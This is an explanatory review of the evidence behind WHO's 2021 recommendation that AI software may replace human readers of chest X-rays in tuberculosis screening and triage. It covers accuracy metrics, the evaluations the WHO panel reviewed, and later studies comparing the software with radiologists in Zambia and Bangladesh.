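# The evidence for letting AI replace human readers in tuberculosis screening

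## What the software reads and which decision it takes over

Tuberculosis is a curable disease caused by the bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*, which spreads through the air and most often attacks the lungs (pulmonary tuberculosis). The World Health Organization (WHO) counted about 1.13 million deaths and 129 new cases per 100,000 people in 2025 (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*). Many people who fall ill never reach treatment, partly because health services do not find them. In 2024, services diagnosed 8.3 million people, about 78% of those who fell ill, according to WHO's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025).

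The chest X-ray is one of the main tools for finding people with tuberculosis. Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that reads a digital chest X-ray and scores how likely it is to show the disease. In March 2021 WHO recommended that, for people aged 15 and over, CAD may replace the human reader, meaning the radiologist, clinician or trained officer who would otherwise interpret the image. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the evidence as low in certainty. The recommendation covers both screening and triage. Screening tests people who have not sought care, few of whom have the disease. Triage sorts people who have come to a clinic with symptoms or risk factors.

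CAD determines who goes on to a laboratory test, but does not diagnose anyone. Most of the difficulty in judging the evidence comes from what happens to the people who are not sent for one.

### Why programmes X-ray people who feel well

Tuberculosis programmes have long started from symptoms, mainly a cough of two weeks or more. This misses people who do not notice they are ill or do not mention it. To estimate how many are missed, countries run prevalence surveys, in which teams visit randomly chosen neighbourhoods, question and X-ray the adults, and collect sputum (phlegm from the lungs) from anyone with a symptom or an abnormal X-ray. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* (Mukherjee, Ndayizigye and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 of these surveys. The symptom questions identified only about half of the people with laboratory-confirmed disease. X-rays identified 83% on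 average, ranging from 49% in Malawi to 99% in Namibia.

The share of people with tuberculosis who count as having no symptoms depends heavily on the definition. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of community surveys covering 602,863 people, 1,944 of them with pulmonary tuberculosis. Among adults with the disease, 82.8% had no persistent cough, 62.5% had no cough at all and 27.7% had no symptom of any kind. *Prevalence of subclinical pulmonary tuberculosis in adults in community settings*, a digest from SPS, a pharmacy service of Britain's National Health Service, reports that about a quarter of those without a cough had enough bacteria in their sputum to show under a microscope. Some of them were therefore probably infecting others. *Asymptomatic Tuberculosis in the Namibia National Tuberculosis Prevalence Survey* (Ruswa, Gunther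 and colleagues, 2026) found that 39.8% of the survey's 123 confirmed cases had none of the four standard symptoms (cough, fever, weight loss, night sweats). Asking only about prolonged cough would have missed 63.0% of the cases.

Some people with tuberculosis report no symptoms because they don't think their symptoms are worth mentioning. In a Vietnamese study that Wang and colleagues describe, 64.8% of people with confirmed tuberculosis reported no respiratory symptoms before the diagnosis, but only 17.8% still reported none after they learned the result.

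An X-ray avoids the problem because it can show patches of inflammation, cavities and fluid around the lung, all of which can appear before a cough or without one. But pneumonia, cancer and old scars can look much the same, so a suspicious X-ray leads to a laboratory test rather than straight to treatment.

The 83% average also overstates how well the X-ray detects tuberculosis, because survey teams took no sputum from people who passed both the questions and the X-ray, so cases missed by both were never counted. Studies that tested everyone's sputum found cases the X-ray missed. Among South African household contacts of tuberculosis patients, universal testing found 18 people without symptoms whom neither symptoms nor an X-ray would have sent for a test, and it raised the number of cases found by 54.5%. In an Indian study of 525 household contacts, 29 had positive cultures, but only two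 of the 29 had an X-ray that suggested tuberculosis. (Both examples come from the review by Wang and colleagues.) Household contacts may have been infected recently, and their disease may be harder to see than the average case, so these figures do not carry over to a whole population, but they do show that the survey figure is too high.

### Too few readers, and readers who disagree

Sub-Saharan Africa has an estimated 0.2 to 5.0 radiologists per million people, compared with 68 in Japan and over 100 in the United States, according to Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*. General practitioners or other staff with no specific training in radiology therefore often interpret the chest X-rays, as the expert panel behind the WHO recommendation noted.

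Trained readers also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of the same image. Raw agreement is a poor measure of consistency because two readers who each call most X-rays normal will often agree by chance. Researchers instead use kappa, which is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, divided by the most it could exceed it. Zero means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *Assessment of non-tuberculosis abnormalities on digital chest x-rays with high CAD4TB scores*, two readers looked for signs of other diseases in X-rays from Zambia and South Africa that a CAD product had scored high. They agreed on 62.9% of the images, and chance alone would have given 54.6%, so kappa was (62.9 − 54.6) / (100 − 54.6), or 0.18.

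That task was hard and open-ended. Readers do better when they only have to say whether an X-ray is consistent with active tuberculosis, but the improvement is smaller than one might hope. In *Development of a Simple Reliable Radiographic Scoring System*, readers agreed on 86.1% of X-rays, with a kappa of 0.52, which implies that they would have agreed on about 71% by chance.

Tanomkiat, Timsina and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a best case for human readers in Thailand. For *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, they recruited six thoracic radiologists with at least 15 years' experience each. The radiologists' agreement on whether an X-ray was "consistent with TB" had a kappa of 0.67. Measured against laboratory results, individual radiologists caught between 77.2% and 91.1% of the people with tuberculosis and correctly cleared between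 87.4% and 98.6% of those without it. Each image went to only three of the six, so part of that spread may come from differences in the images. The set was also easy in some respects, because more than half of the 1,097 X-rays came from tuberculosis patients and the researchers excluded people with HIV, in whom the disease often looks less typical.

Navuluri and colleagues measured agreement under the less ideal conditions of an ordinary hospital, using 240 X-rays from inpatients in Eldoret, Kenya. A Kenyan radiologist, an American radiologist and a pair of American lung physicians working together each read the X-rays independently. Kappa was 0.59 for whether the X-ray was normal and 0.31 for cavities, a classic sign of tuberculosis. Agreement was probably lower because the readers worked from photographs of the films and the form offered four possible answers about cavities.

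Human readers vary widely in accuracy, so a product that is "as accurate as a human reader" can match one reader and fall well short of another. A given version of a CAD product returns the same score for the same image every time, which removes one source of error, but that score can still be wrong.

### From X-ray to treatment

A radiographer takes a digital chest X-ray, and CAD software analyses the image on a local computer or on a server reached over the internet. Most current products are deep neural networks, programs that learn from large collections of X-rays which visual patterns go with the disease. The software usually produces an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 depending on the product, and a heatmap marking the suspicious area.

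The score ranks people by how suspicious their images look, but it is not a probability. Stop TB Partnership's *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*, a 2021 guide for programmes, warns that an image scoring 0.4 is not necessarily twice as likely to show tuberculosis as one scoring 0.2, and that a 0.5 from one product need not mean the same as a 0.5 from another.

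The programme sets a threshold score in advance. Anyone who scores at or above it gives sputum for a confirmatory test. This is usually a molecular test such as Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material, or a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium (this can take weeks). People who test positive get a course of drugs. Anyone who scores below the threshold normally gets no sputum test.

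Computer-aided detection (CAD) software takes over the reading of the X-ray. A human reader judges both how suspicious the image looks and whether that is suspicious enough to justify a test. With CAD, the software makes the first judgement, and whoever sets the threshold makes the second, once, for thousands of people who have not yet been X-rayed. A radiologist looking for tuberculosis may also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart, and the WHO panel listed the loss of such findings as a drawback of CAD. Several products now report other abnormalities too, but the Stop TB Partnership guide found little independent evidence on how well they do it.

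If the software flags a healthy person, that person goes through some worry and an unnecessary sputum test, which will usually correct the mistake. If it clears someone who has tuberculosis, that person goes home without a sputum test, perhaps reassured, and the programme has no record of the mistake.

Human readers also miss cases. In a study in rural South Africa that Wang and colleagues discuss, a radiologist marked 19 of 99 laboratory-confirmed cases as having normal lungs. Fifteen of the 19 had no symptoms, so a programme relying on symptoms and the radiologist would have missed them. The study found them because it used a CAD threshold so low that 59.6% of all participants had to give sputum.

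The confirmatory test is a good safeguard against false alarms, but it also misses some people the software correctly flags. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, Xpert detected only 62% to 77% of culture-confirmed cases in the four African surveys that reported this figure. Some people cannot cough up any sputum to test.

The consequences of a missed case also differ between screening and triage. A triage patient whom the software clears is already at a clinic with an unexplained cough, and under WHO's definition of triage the next step is to investigate other causes. A person cleared in a screening round had no complaint and so has no particular reason to come back.

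### What the accuracy figures mean

Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the reading flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reading clears. For CAD, both depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more people with tuberculosis but also refers more people without it, so a sensitivity figure means little without the matching specificity.

Researchers often report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of people without the disease who are flagged at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing how well products rank people, but a programme operates at one threshold, where two products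 with the same AUC can perform quite differently.

None of these measures gives the probability that a referred person has tuberculosis. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not. Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of people tested who have the disease. WHO puts prevalence at typically under 5% in screening and 10% to 20% in triage.

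Take a reading with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity, apply it to 10,000 people, and suppose for simplicity that the sputum test is perfect.

| | Screening, 1% prevalence | Triage, 15% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis | 100 | 1,500 |
| Flagged, with tuberculosis | 90 | 1,350 |
| Cleared, with tuberculosis | 10 | 150 |
| Flagged, without tuberculosis | 3,960 | 3,400 |
| Cleared, without tuberculosis | 5,940 | 5,100 |
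| Positive predictive value | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| Sputum tests per case found | 45 | 3.5 |

The software is the same in both columns, but a flagged person has about a 2% chance of disease in the first and about 28% in the second. Even the first column's 1% prevalence is high for a general population. The African surveys found between 119 cases per 100,000 people in Rwanda and 737 in South Africa. With the same accuracy, a programme would need about 61 sputum tests to find each case at South Africa's prevalence and about 374 at Rwanda's. This is the main practical argument for screening higher-risk groups instead of everybody.

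The table may overstate how well screening works because it assumes that sensitivity stays at 90%. WHO notes that screening tends to find TB at an earlier stage, when signs on the X-ray are fainter, so a threshold that detects 90% of cases in a clinic may detect fewer in a village.

A negative predictive value of 99.8% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because at 1% prevalence a programme that cleared all 10,000 people without looking at an X-ray would be right 99% of the time. For the people screened, the ten cases missed among the 5,950 cleared matter more, and the programme's own records cannot reveal them. If a programme finds 60 cases, its records cannot show whether it screened about 67 people with the disease at 90% sensitivity or 100 at 60% sensitivity.

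Researchers can find out how many tuberculosis cases a reading missed only by testing sputum from people it cleared. Studies that skip this step tend to overstate sensitivity, an error called verification bias. Testing cleared people is expensive because, at 1% prevalence, it takes about 595 tests to find each missed case.

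## The evidence behind the WHO recommendation of 2021

Until about 2019, most evidence on how CAD performed on real patients came from one product, CAD4TB, which a group at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands first used in the field in 2010. The panel that WHO convened in 2020 had broader evidence, covering three products and more than 38,000 people. But that evidence was still unpublished, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the one the panel drew.

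### The first tests of the software

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Pulmonary Tuberculosis in Chest Radiographs*, Breuninger, van Ginneken and colleagues (2014) ran CAD4TB on X-rays from 861 adults at a clinic in Bagamoyo, Tanzania. Nearly all had a cough of two weeks or more along with other signs of tuberculosis. The clinic took sputum from everyone for culture, whatever the X-ray showed, so the study largely avoided verification bias. Cultures confirmed tuberculosis in 194 people. The software, which then worked by measuring the texture, shape and symmetry of the lungs, had an AUC of 0.84.

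An experienced chest physician and a clinical officer (a health worker with less training than a doctor) read the same X-rays. The officer had taken a one-week course in reading them. Counting only findings consistent with active tuberculosis, the physician caught 78% of the cases and cleared 85% of the people without the disease, while the officer caught 76% and cleared 65%. When Breuninger and colleagues set the software's threshold to match each reader's sensitivity, the software cleared more people without the disease than the officer did and fewer than the physician. Both differences were statistically significant.

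One physician and one officer are too few to represent their professions. The AUC also comes from only 427 of the 861 patients: the 194 cases and 233 people whose tests were all negative and who had recovered five months later. The other half included 270 people whose status the doctors could not settle, and clinics see such patients too. The software did much worse on people whose disease only culture could detect (AUC 0.67) than on people with enough bacteria in their sputum to show under a microscope (0.90). It also did worse on people with HIV (0.79) than on people without it (0.89).

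The next large test used a very different population, people X-rayed by a mobile unit that toured homeless hostels, prisons and drug treatment services in London between 2005 and 2010. Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, ran a later version of CAD4TB on one X-ray from each of 38,961 people, 87 of whom had tuberculosis. The AUC was 0.90. At a threshold that caught 83 of the 87, the software cleared 55.7% of the people without tuberculosis. To catch all 87, the researchers had to lower the threshold until the software cleared only 29.1%.

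Melendez and colleagues proposed using the software as a first filter that would clear about half the X-rays and leave about 17,300 for a human to read. This is more cautious than the use WHO later endorsed. The sensitivity figure depends on the human reader the software might replace. A radiographer had already read every X-ray, and the researchers counted as cases the 87 people whom doctors had then put on treatment, 61 of whom had a positive culture. Anyone with tuberculosis whom the radiographer had cleared would probably appear in the data as healthy. The software therefore caught 95% of the cases that the existing service had found, which may be well short of 95% of all cases.

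Neither study was independent of CAD4TB's developers. The Radboud group that created the software ran it for the Tanzanian study, and the London study's team included staff of Thirona, the company that produced it.

Products other than CAD4TB had hardly any clinical evidence. *Are studies on AI for tuberculosis really valid?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a systematic review of 53 studies published between January 2005 and February 2019. In 40 of them, researchers described how they built an algorithm and how it performed in training and testing. The other 13 tested an existing algorithm clinically, and all 13 used CAD4TB.

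An algorithm's score during development can be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Sathitratanacheewin, Sunanta and Pongpirul showed this in 2020 with a neural network trained on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Its AUC was 0.85 on other images from the same hospital and 0.71 on images from the US National Institutes of Health. A drop that large is enough to make a useful test mediocre, although the labels on the American images may account for part of it, since the collection was not assembled for tuberculosis research.

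A review for WHO's expert consultation in September 2016 found few studies of CAD's accuracy, many of them seriously flawed in method. WHO therefore recommended that programmes use CAD only in research that would add to the evidence, according to its leaflet *Chest Radiography in Tuberculosis Detection* (2016).

It also called for evaluators to run the software on a standard library of X-rays, each with the person's clinical details and tuberculosis diagnosis. The library should represent the people on whom programmes would use the software, which means one population for screening and another for triage. Developers should never have access to the images to build, train or evaluate their software, because software can do very well on images it has already learned from. Running every product on the same images also means that differences in score reflect the products and not the patients.

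### What the panel had in front of it

WHO's panel, the Guideline Development Group, had 20 members, including epidemiologists, clinicians, managers of national tuberculosis programmes and representatives of civil society. It met online in 13 three-hour sessions between June and October 2020, and CAD was one of a dozen questions on its agenda. Under the rules in WHO's *Web Annex A. Methods and Expert Panels* (2021), the panel aimed for consensus, and if it could not reach one, a recommendation needed the votes of at least 80% of the members. Helen Ayles, who had helped develop early versions of CAD4TB and whose research consortium received the software at a reduced rate, took no part in the session on CAD.

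WHO looked for independent evaluations that met its earlier criteria. It included every product that by January 2020 had a CE mark, which shows conformity with European rules. The three products were CAD4TB version 6 from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, Lunit INSIGHT CXR from Lunit in South Korea, and qXR version 2 from Qure.ai in India. WHO hid the brand names from the panel, so the members judged CAD as a class of technology.

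The panel saw three evaluations of screening and three of triage. WHO's *Web Annex B. GRADE Summary of Findings Tables* (2021) lists all six as unpublished. FIND, a Geneva non-profit that evaluates diagnostic tests, was responsible for three of them, including one with the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the United Nations migration agency. Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership led two, and Gamuchirai Tavaziva, Faiz Ahmad Khan and colleagues in Montreal produced the sixth.

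| Use | Evaluators | People whose X-rays they used |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | FIND | Participants in screening studies in South Africa, the Netherlands, Vietnam and the Philippines |
| Screening | FIND and the IOM | Migrants whom the IOM screened before they moved |
| Screening | Qin and colleagues | Participants in South Africa's national prevalence survey |
| Triage | FIND | Patients at referral hospitals, most of them in Germany, and people having check-ups in Japan |
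| Triage | Qin and colleagues | People attending for tuberculosis testing in Bangladesh |
| Triage | Tavaziva and colleagues | Patients from several earlier triage studies, whose individual records the team combined |

The FIND team declared that it had used qXR and Lunit's product free of charge and had received free technical advice from the makers of all three products, though it paid a licence fee for CAD4TB. WHO judged that none of this was a conflict of interest. Several of the evaluators also prepared the evidence summaries for the panel, so the panel relied on the evaluators' account of results that outside scientists had not yet been able to examine. However, WHO arranged a separate assessment of the evaluations' quality, and the evaluators did not help formulate the recommendation.

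Because a product's accuracy depends on its threshold, the evaluators set each one at the score that caught 90% of the people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis and reported how many of the others it cleared. They compared the results with those of human readers who had interpreted X-rays in the same studies. Because the evaluations used different methods, the evaluators could not pool the results into one estimate, so they gave the panel ranges from the worst result to the best across all three products and all three evaluations for each use.

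| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | CAD | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | Human | 82–98% | 14–63% |
| Triage | CAD | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |
| WHO's minimum target | | 90% | 70% |

One figure in this table differs between WHO's documents. The guideline gives the human readers' sensitivity in screening as 82–93%, while the annex gives it as 82–98%. In the annex's example of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis, human readers would detect 82 to 98 of the 100 cases. That fits only the higher figure, so the 93% in the guideline is probably a misprint. The difference matters because the lower figure makes the best human result look much closer to the software's than it was.

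In screening, neither CAD nor the human readers reached the 70% specificity target, though the best CAD result was four percentage points short. In triage, the best CAD result exceeded the target and no human result did.

The low specificity in screening is surprising because WHO reports in the same guideline that human readers looking for any abnormality on a chest X-ray correctly clear 89% of people without tuberculosis, on average across 22 studies. The difference comes from which people the studies included. Most of the 22 studies took sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray and counted everyone else as free of tuberculosis. This added many people with normal lungs, who are easy to clear. The CAD evaluations included only people with a laboratory result. In most screening studies, these people had already been selected because of symptoms or an earlier X-ray reading,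 so those without tuberculosis often had abnormal lungs. About 14% of the people in the screening evaluations had tuberculosis (1,325 of 9,716), although WHO puts the usual figure in screening at under 5%.

A programme cannot use the 23–66% range to predict how many healthy people it will refer, because the software would probably clear a much larger share of them among ordinary villagers.

It is unclear from the evaluations whether this selection favoured the software or the readers. The data mostly left out people who had no symptoms and whom an earlier reader had cleared. Some of them had tuberculosis that the software might have caught, so leaving them out hides an advantage of the software, but it also hides the false alarms the software might have raised among the healthy people. The evaluations fell short of WHO's own condition that the people in a test library should be representative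 of those whom programmes would screen.

### From overlapping ranges to a recommendation

The panel mainly argued that the performance of both software and human readers varied greatly between settings and that their ranges overlapped substantially, so the data suggested "little difference between the two". It concluded that CAD could be considered accurate when compared with human readers. WHO had already announced this late in 2020 in its *Rapid communication on systematic screening for tuberculosis*, which described the performance of software and readers as similar and added that CAD might need adjusting to each setting.

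Software could also let programmes with few readers screen people whom they would otherwise not X-ray, and the panel expected this to make access to care more equal. The panel also argued that the comparison with human readers was probably unfair to the software, because the readers in the evaluations may have been more skilled than the staff who read X-rays in many clinics.

Some evidence outside the panel's six evaluations supports that last point. In the Tanzanian study, for example, the software did better than the clinical officer and worse than the chest physician. India's experience suggests how reading skills can decline across a whole health service. For more than 30 years after 1962, its national tuberculosis programme trained district officers largely to diagnose the disease from X-rays, in a course that originally lasted three months. After a change of strategy in the 1990s, the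 course shrank to two weeks and no longer covered X-ray reading, according to the longer WHO document *Chest radiography in tuberculosis detection* (2016).

The argument for the software is strong for a rural clinic with no radiologist and weak for a hospital that has one, but the recommendation covers both. The panel also had no figures comparing everyday readers with the software, so the size of the software's supposed advantage was a reasonable guess.

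The panel also relied on judgement about the benefits for access. WHO had decided in advance to assess screening tools by their sensitivity and specificity, so the panel had no systematic evidence on whether programmes that used CAD found more people with tuberculosis or got more of them onto treatment.

The panel weighed all this against the loss of human readers' ability to spot other lung diseases. It had no data on any product's ability to detect those diseases.

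### What "conditional" and "low certainty" mean

WHO says CAD "may be used in place of human readers" and labels this a "conditional recommendation, low certainty of evidence", where "conditional" is the strength of the recommendation and "low certainty" is the level of confidence in the evidence.

WHO rates the certainty of medical evidence with GRADE, a widely used method that has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. "Low" means that the panel has limited confidence in the estimate and that the true figure may be substantially different.

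Studies of a test's accuracy usually start at "high" and lose a level for each serious problem. For CAD, the figures on people with tuberculosis lost one level and ended at "moderate". The screening figures lost it because the evaluations covered only people who had had a laboratory test. The triage figures lost it because some participants were not really triage patients and because FIND had symptom data for only 59% of its patients. The figures on people without tuberculosis lost a second level because the ranges were so wide, and ended at "low", which is also the rating the recommendation carries.

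The rating for triage could easily have been lower. The reviewers noted that results might differ by HIV status and by how many bacteria people had in their sputum, and that two of the three evaluations lacked the data to check this. GRADE allows a separate deduction for results that disagree with one another, and a specificity that ranges from 25% to 79% seems to warrant one. The reviewers did not make it because they had already deducted a level for the width of the range. A third deduction would have lowered the rating to "very low", which WHO defines as meaning that the true figure is likely to be substantially different from the estimate.

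A recommendation is strong if the panel was confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, and conditional if it thought they probably do but was unsure. WHO lists possible reasons for being unsure, including limited evidence, imprecise estimates and benefits that might not be worth the cost. The first two clearly applied to CAD, and WHO added that its cost-effectiveness would depend on the setting, including what human readers earn there.

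WHO can make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence. In the same guideline, it strongly recommends screening in prisons on evidence it rates as very low certainty, because prisoners are at such high risk. The panel could likewise have used the shortage of readers to justify a strong recommendation for AI, but it made a conditional one.

The recommendation has several further limits:

- It covers only frontal views of the chest on digital X-rays. It does not apply to views from the side or at an angle, and WHO does not know whether it holds for X-rays on film.
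- The analysis counted only tuberculosis of the lungs that a laboratory had confirmed. It may not hold for disease elsewhere in the body, or for patients whom doctors diagnose without a positive test.
- It extends to other products only if testing by outsiders shows that they are not inferior to the three that the panel reviewed.

The recommendation applies only to people aged 15 and older, including those with HIV, although the panel had little evidence on people with HIV. WHO asked for studies that report CAD's performance separately for different groups of people in its list of research gaps.

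The clause on other products does not state which of the reviewed products' results a new product has to match, or how closely. The specificity of the reviewed products ranged from 23% to 79%, depending on the product, the setting and the use. Later reviews of individual products had to work out the standard.

### Whether the ranges can bear the conclusion

The ranges for human readers and software can overlap even when one is better at every site. Suppose human readers clear 40%, 50% and 60% of healthy people at three sites, and the software clears 30%, 40% and 50% at the same sites. The ranges, 40–60% and 30–50%, overlap by half, yet the software is ten points worse at every site. A sound comparison would calculate the difference between software and reader on the same X-rays at each site, then examine how much that difference varies. The published ranges don't show which results are paired.

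The loss affects WHO's own estimates of what a switch to CAD would mean. For every 1,000 people screened, 5 of them with tuberculosis, the annex estimates that CAD would send between 36 and 93 fewer healthy people for a sputum test than human readers would. The reviewers got this figure by subtracting the worst CAD result from the worst human result and the best from the best, but those results may come from different evaluations. The ranges allow anything from 393 more unnecessary tests with CAD to 522 fewer. The true difference is very probably far from both extremes, since software and readers were tested on similar images within each evaluation. But the ranges alone cannot narrow it down to between 36 and 93.

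A range also gives every result equal weight. FIND contributed about 3% of the triage data and had laboratory results for only 54% of its participants, but a result from its evaluation could still be the highest or lowest in the triage range.

The panel's best defence is that it had to decide only whether programmes might reasonably use the software, often in places where the alternative is a poorly trained reader or no X-ray at all. It did not have to show that software and readers were equal. The ranges show that CAD is not far worse than a competent reader, which could be enough for a recommendation worded as "may". But that is a weaker claim than "little difference between the two", and it fits places that lack readers better than places that have them.

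Researchers usually show that a replacement is good enough with a non-inferiority test. They fix in advance the largest loss they would accept, say five percentage points of sensitivity, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. WHO reports no such margin for CAD against human readers. If the evaluators had been able to pool the 1,325 confirmed cases, chance alone would have shifted a sensitivity of 90% by only about 1.6 points either way. Real variation between settings, products and readers, along with the differences in method, prevented pooling.

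That variation is also a reasonable defence of the panel on this point. A non-inferiority margin needs a stable comparator, and the sensitivity of human readers in screening ranged from 82% to 98%. Software that was non-inferior to the least sensitive readers could be 16 points less sensitive than the best. WHO did have a fixed standard, its target of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, but almost no software or human readers met it. Each evaluation could still have tested the software against its own readers with a margin set in advance, and the panel could then have looked at how often the software passed. Researchers published more direct comparisons with readers in later years.

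The evaluators set each software threshold to reach about 90% sensitivity in the same patients on whom they then measured the result. The reported sensitivities of 90–92% in screening and 90–91% in triage were therefore guaranteed and do not show how well the software works. Only the specificity does, and it is hard to compare with that of the human readers, who worked at other sensitivities. A reader who catches 96% of cases will usually clear fewer healthy people than software set to catch 90%, even if the reader is no worse at reading X-rays. Breuninger and colleagues avoided this problem in 2014 by matching the software's sensitivity to each reader's before comparing specificity.

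Fixing the sensitivity was still a sensible way to compare three products whose scores run on different scales. But the evaluations had shown that the same product at the same threshold could perform very differently from place to place, so WHO calls it "essential" to calibrate the threshold for each product, setting and population. Its operational handbook refers programmes to a protocol and a web tool for this.

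Calibration requires X-rays and laboratory results from local people, including some whom the software would clear. This testing is expensive, and most programmes skip it. A programme that instead uses a threshold set elsewhere has no particular reason to expect the 90% sensitivity on which the panel based its comparison.

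## How the software compared with human readers in published studies, 2020 to 2024

From 2020 onwards, researchers published studies comparing software and human readers on the same X-rays, a comparison missing from the ranges the WHO panel considered. In most of these studies, the best products correctly cleared more people without tuberculosis than ordinary radiologists did, while detecting the same share of cases. Most of that advantage disappeared when the software was compared with a very experienced reader, and some products did much worse. The evidence is much stronger for triage than for screening.

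### Matching a score to a judgement

The software's sensitivity and specificity depend on its threshold, so comparing it with a reader at a single threshold mixes up how well it ranks X-rays with how cautiously someone set it. To separate the two, researchers move the threshold until the software matches the reader's sensitivity, then compare specificity, as Breuninger and colleagues did in Tanzania. They can also match specificity and compare sensitivity.

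*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* (Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues, 2024) tested software built by Google. The study enrolled adults at three health facilities in Lusaka, Zambia, who had symptoms, lived with a tuberculosis patient or had just learned that they had HIV. All of them were asked to give sputum. The team counted a person as having tuberculosis if a culture grew the bacterium or if Xpert Ultra, a more sensitive successor to Xpert, clearly detected it. Of the 1,827 people with a conclusive result, 192 had the disease. Ten radiologists in India, with 6 to 12 years' experience, read the X-rays without any clinical information. The team chose two thresholds for the software in advance.

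| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten radiologists, average | 76% | 82% |
| Software, high-sensitivity threshold | 87% | 70% |
| Software, balanced threshold | 78% | 82% |

At the high-sensitivity threshold, the software caught 11 percentage points more of the cases than the average radiologist and cleared 12 points fewer of the people without tuberculosis. Among these patients, that means about 21 more cases found and 196 more unnecessary sputum tests. At a threshold matching the radiologists' sensitivity, the software cleared 1.2 points more of the people without tuberculosis, and at one matching their specificity, it caught 2.1 points more of the cases. The software and the radiologists therefore read these X-rays about equally well, and nearly all of the 11- and 12-point differences came from where the threshold was set.

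The team's main test used the high-sensitivity threshold, at which the software met the five-point non-inferiority margin for sensitivity but not for specificity. The paper's conclusion that the software was non-inferior to radiologists is based on the balanced threshold, which the team had also fixed beforehand but had labelled exploratory. The conclusion is still reasonable, because the matched figures support it.

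### Triage, where the software did best

Zhi Zhen Qin, who had led two of the evaluations for the WHO panel, also led the largest published comparison. *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (Qin, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) used X-rays from 23,954 people aged 15 and over who came to three tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. The centres took sputum for Xpert from everyone, whatever the X-ray showed, and 3,675 people (15.3%) tested positive.

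Three Bangladeshi radiologists, with ten years', six years' and one year's experience, divided up the X-rays, so each was read once. They sorted them into four groups: highly suggestive of tuberculosis, possibly tuberculosis, abnormal for another reason, and normal. This gave Qin and colleagues three possible cutoffs for a positive reading. If only "highly suggestive" counted as positive, the radiologists caught 38.9% of the cases, which is too few for a programme. The other two cutoffs are more useful, and for each, the researchers set every product's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. InferRead DR and JF CXR-1, both from Chinese companies, were new to published research of this kind. The WHO panel had reviewed the other three products, though it had seen older versions of CAD4TB and qXR.

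| Specificity | At 88.5% sensitivity ("possibly tuberculosis" or stronger) | At 95.0% sensitivity (any abnormality) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 62.5% | 45.7% |
| qXR | 76.7% | 63.5% |
| CAD4TB | 75.8% | 58.5% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR | 70.3% | 47.8% |
| InferRead DR | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| JF CXR-1 | 64.1% | 49.0% |

All five products beat the radiologists. The data included more than 20,000 healthy people, so even the smallest difference is statistically significant, but the differences vary greatly in size. At 88.5% sensitivity, qXR would have spared about 2,900 people an unnecessary Xpert test, and JF CXR-1 about 330.

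The size of a lead also depends on which figure the researchers hold fixed. CAD4TB's lead at that setting is 13 points of specificity. Going by its published results at nearby thresholds, if the researchers had instead held specificity at the radiologists' 62.5%, CAD4TB would have detected about 94% of the cases, a lead of five points of sensitivity. In this range, CAD4TB loses roughly three points of specificity for each extra point of sensitivity, so its lead looks larger when measured in specificity.

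The smaller leads may not reflect better reading, because averaging the results of several readers makes them look slightly worse than they are. For example, CAD4TB has 88.5% sensitivity and 75.8% specificity at one threshold in the table, and 95.0% and 58.5% at the other. Treated as two readers, these settings average 91.8% sensitivity and 67.2% specificity. But at a single threshold with 91.8% sensitivity, CAD4TB has a specificity of about 69%, roughly two points above that average. The three Dhaka radiologists probably differed in how readily they called an X-ray suspicious, and that alone could produce leads as large as those of InferRead DR and JF CXR-1 at 88.5% sensitivity. The same effect might also explain the 1.2-point lead in Zambia, but the 13- and 14-point leads of CAD4TB and qXR are far too large for it to explain.

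The radiologists also worked at some disadvantage. They read compressed copies of the X-rays that the clinics emailed them, and they knew only the patient's age and sex, whereas a doctor at the clinic would also know about symptoms. But they read only 15 to 20 of these images a day, so tiredness is unlikely to explain their results.

Of the people in the Dhaka study, 98.4% had at least one symptom, and about three-quarters had been referred by a doctor or clinic. About 1.4% came through community screening or contact tracing. The study is therefore a good test of triage but offers little guidance on screening.

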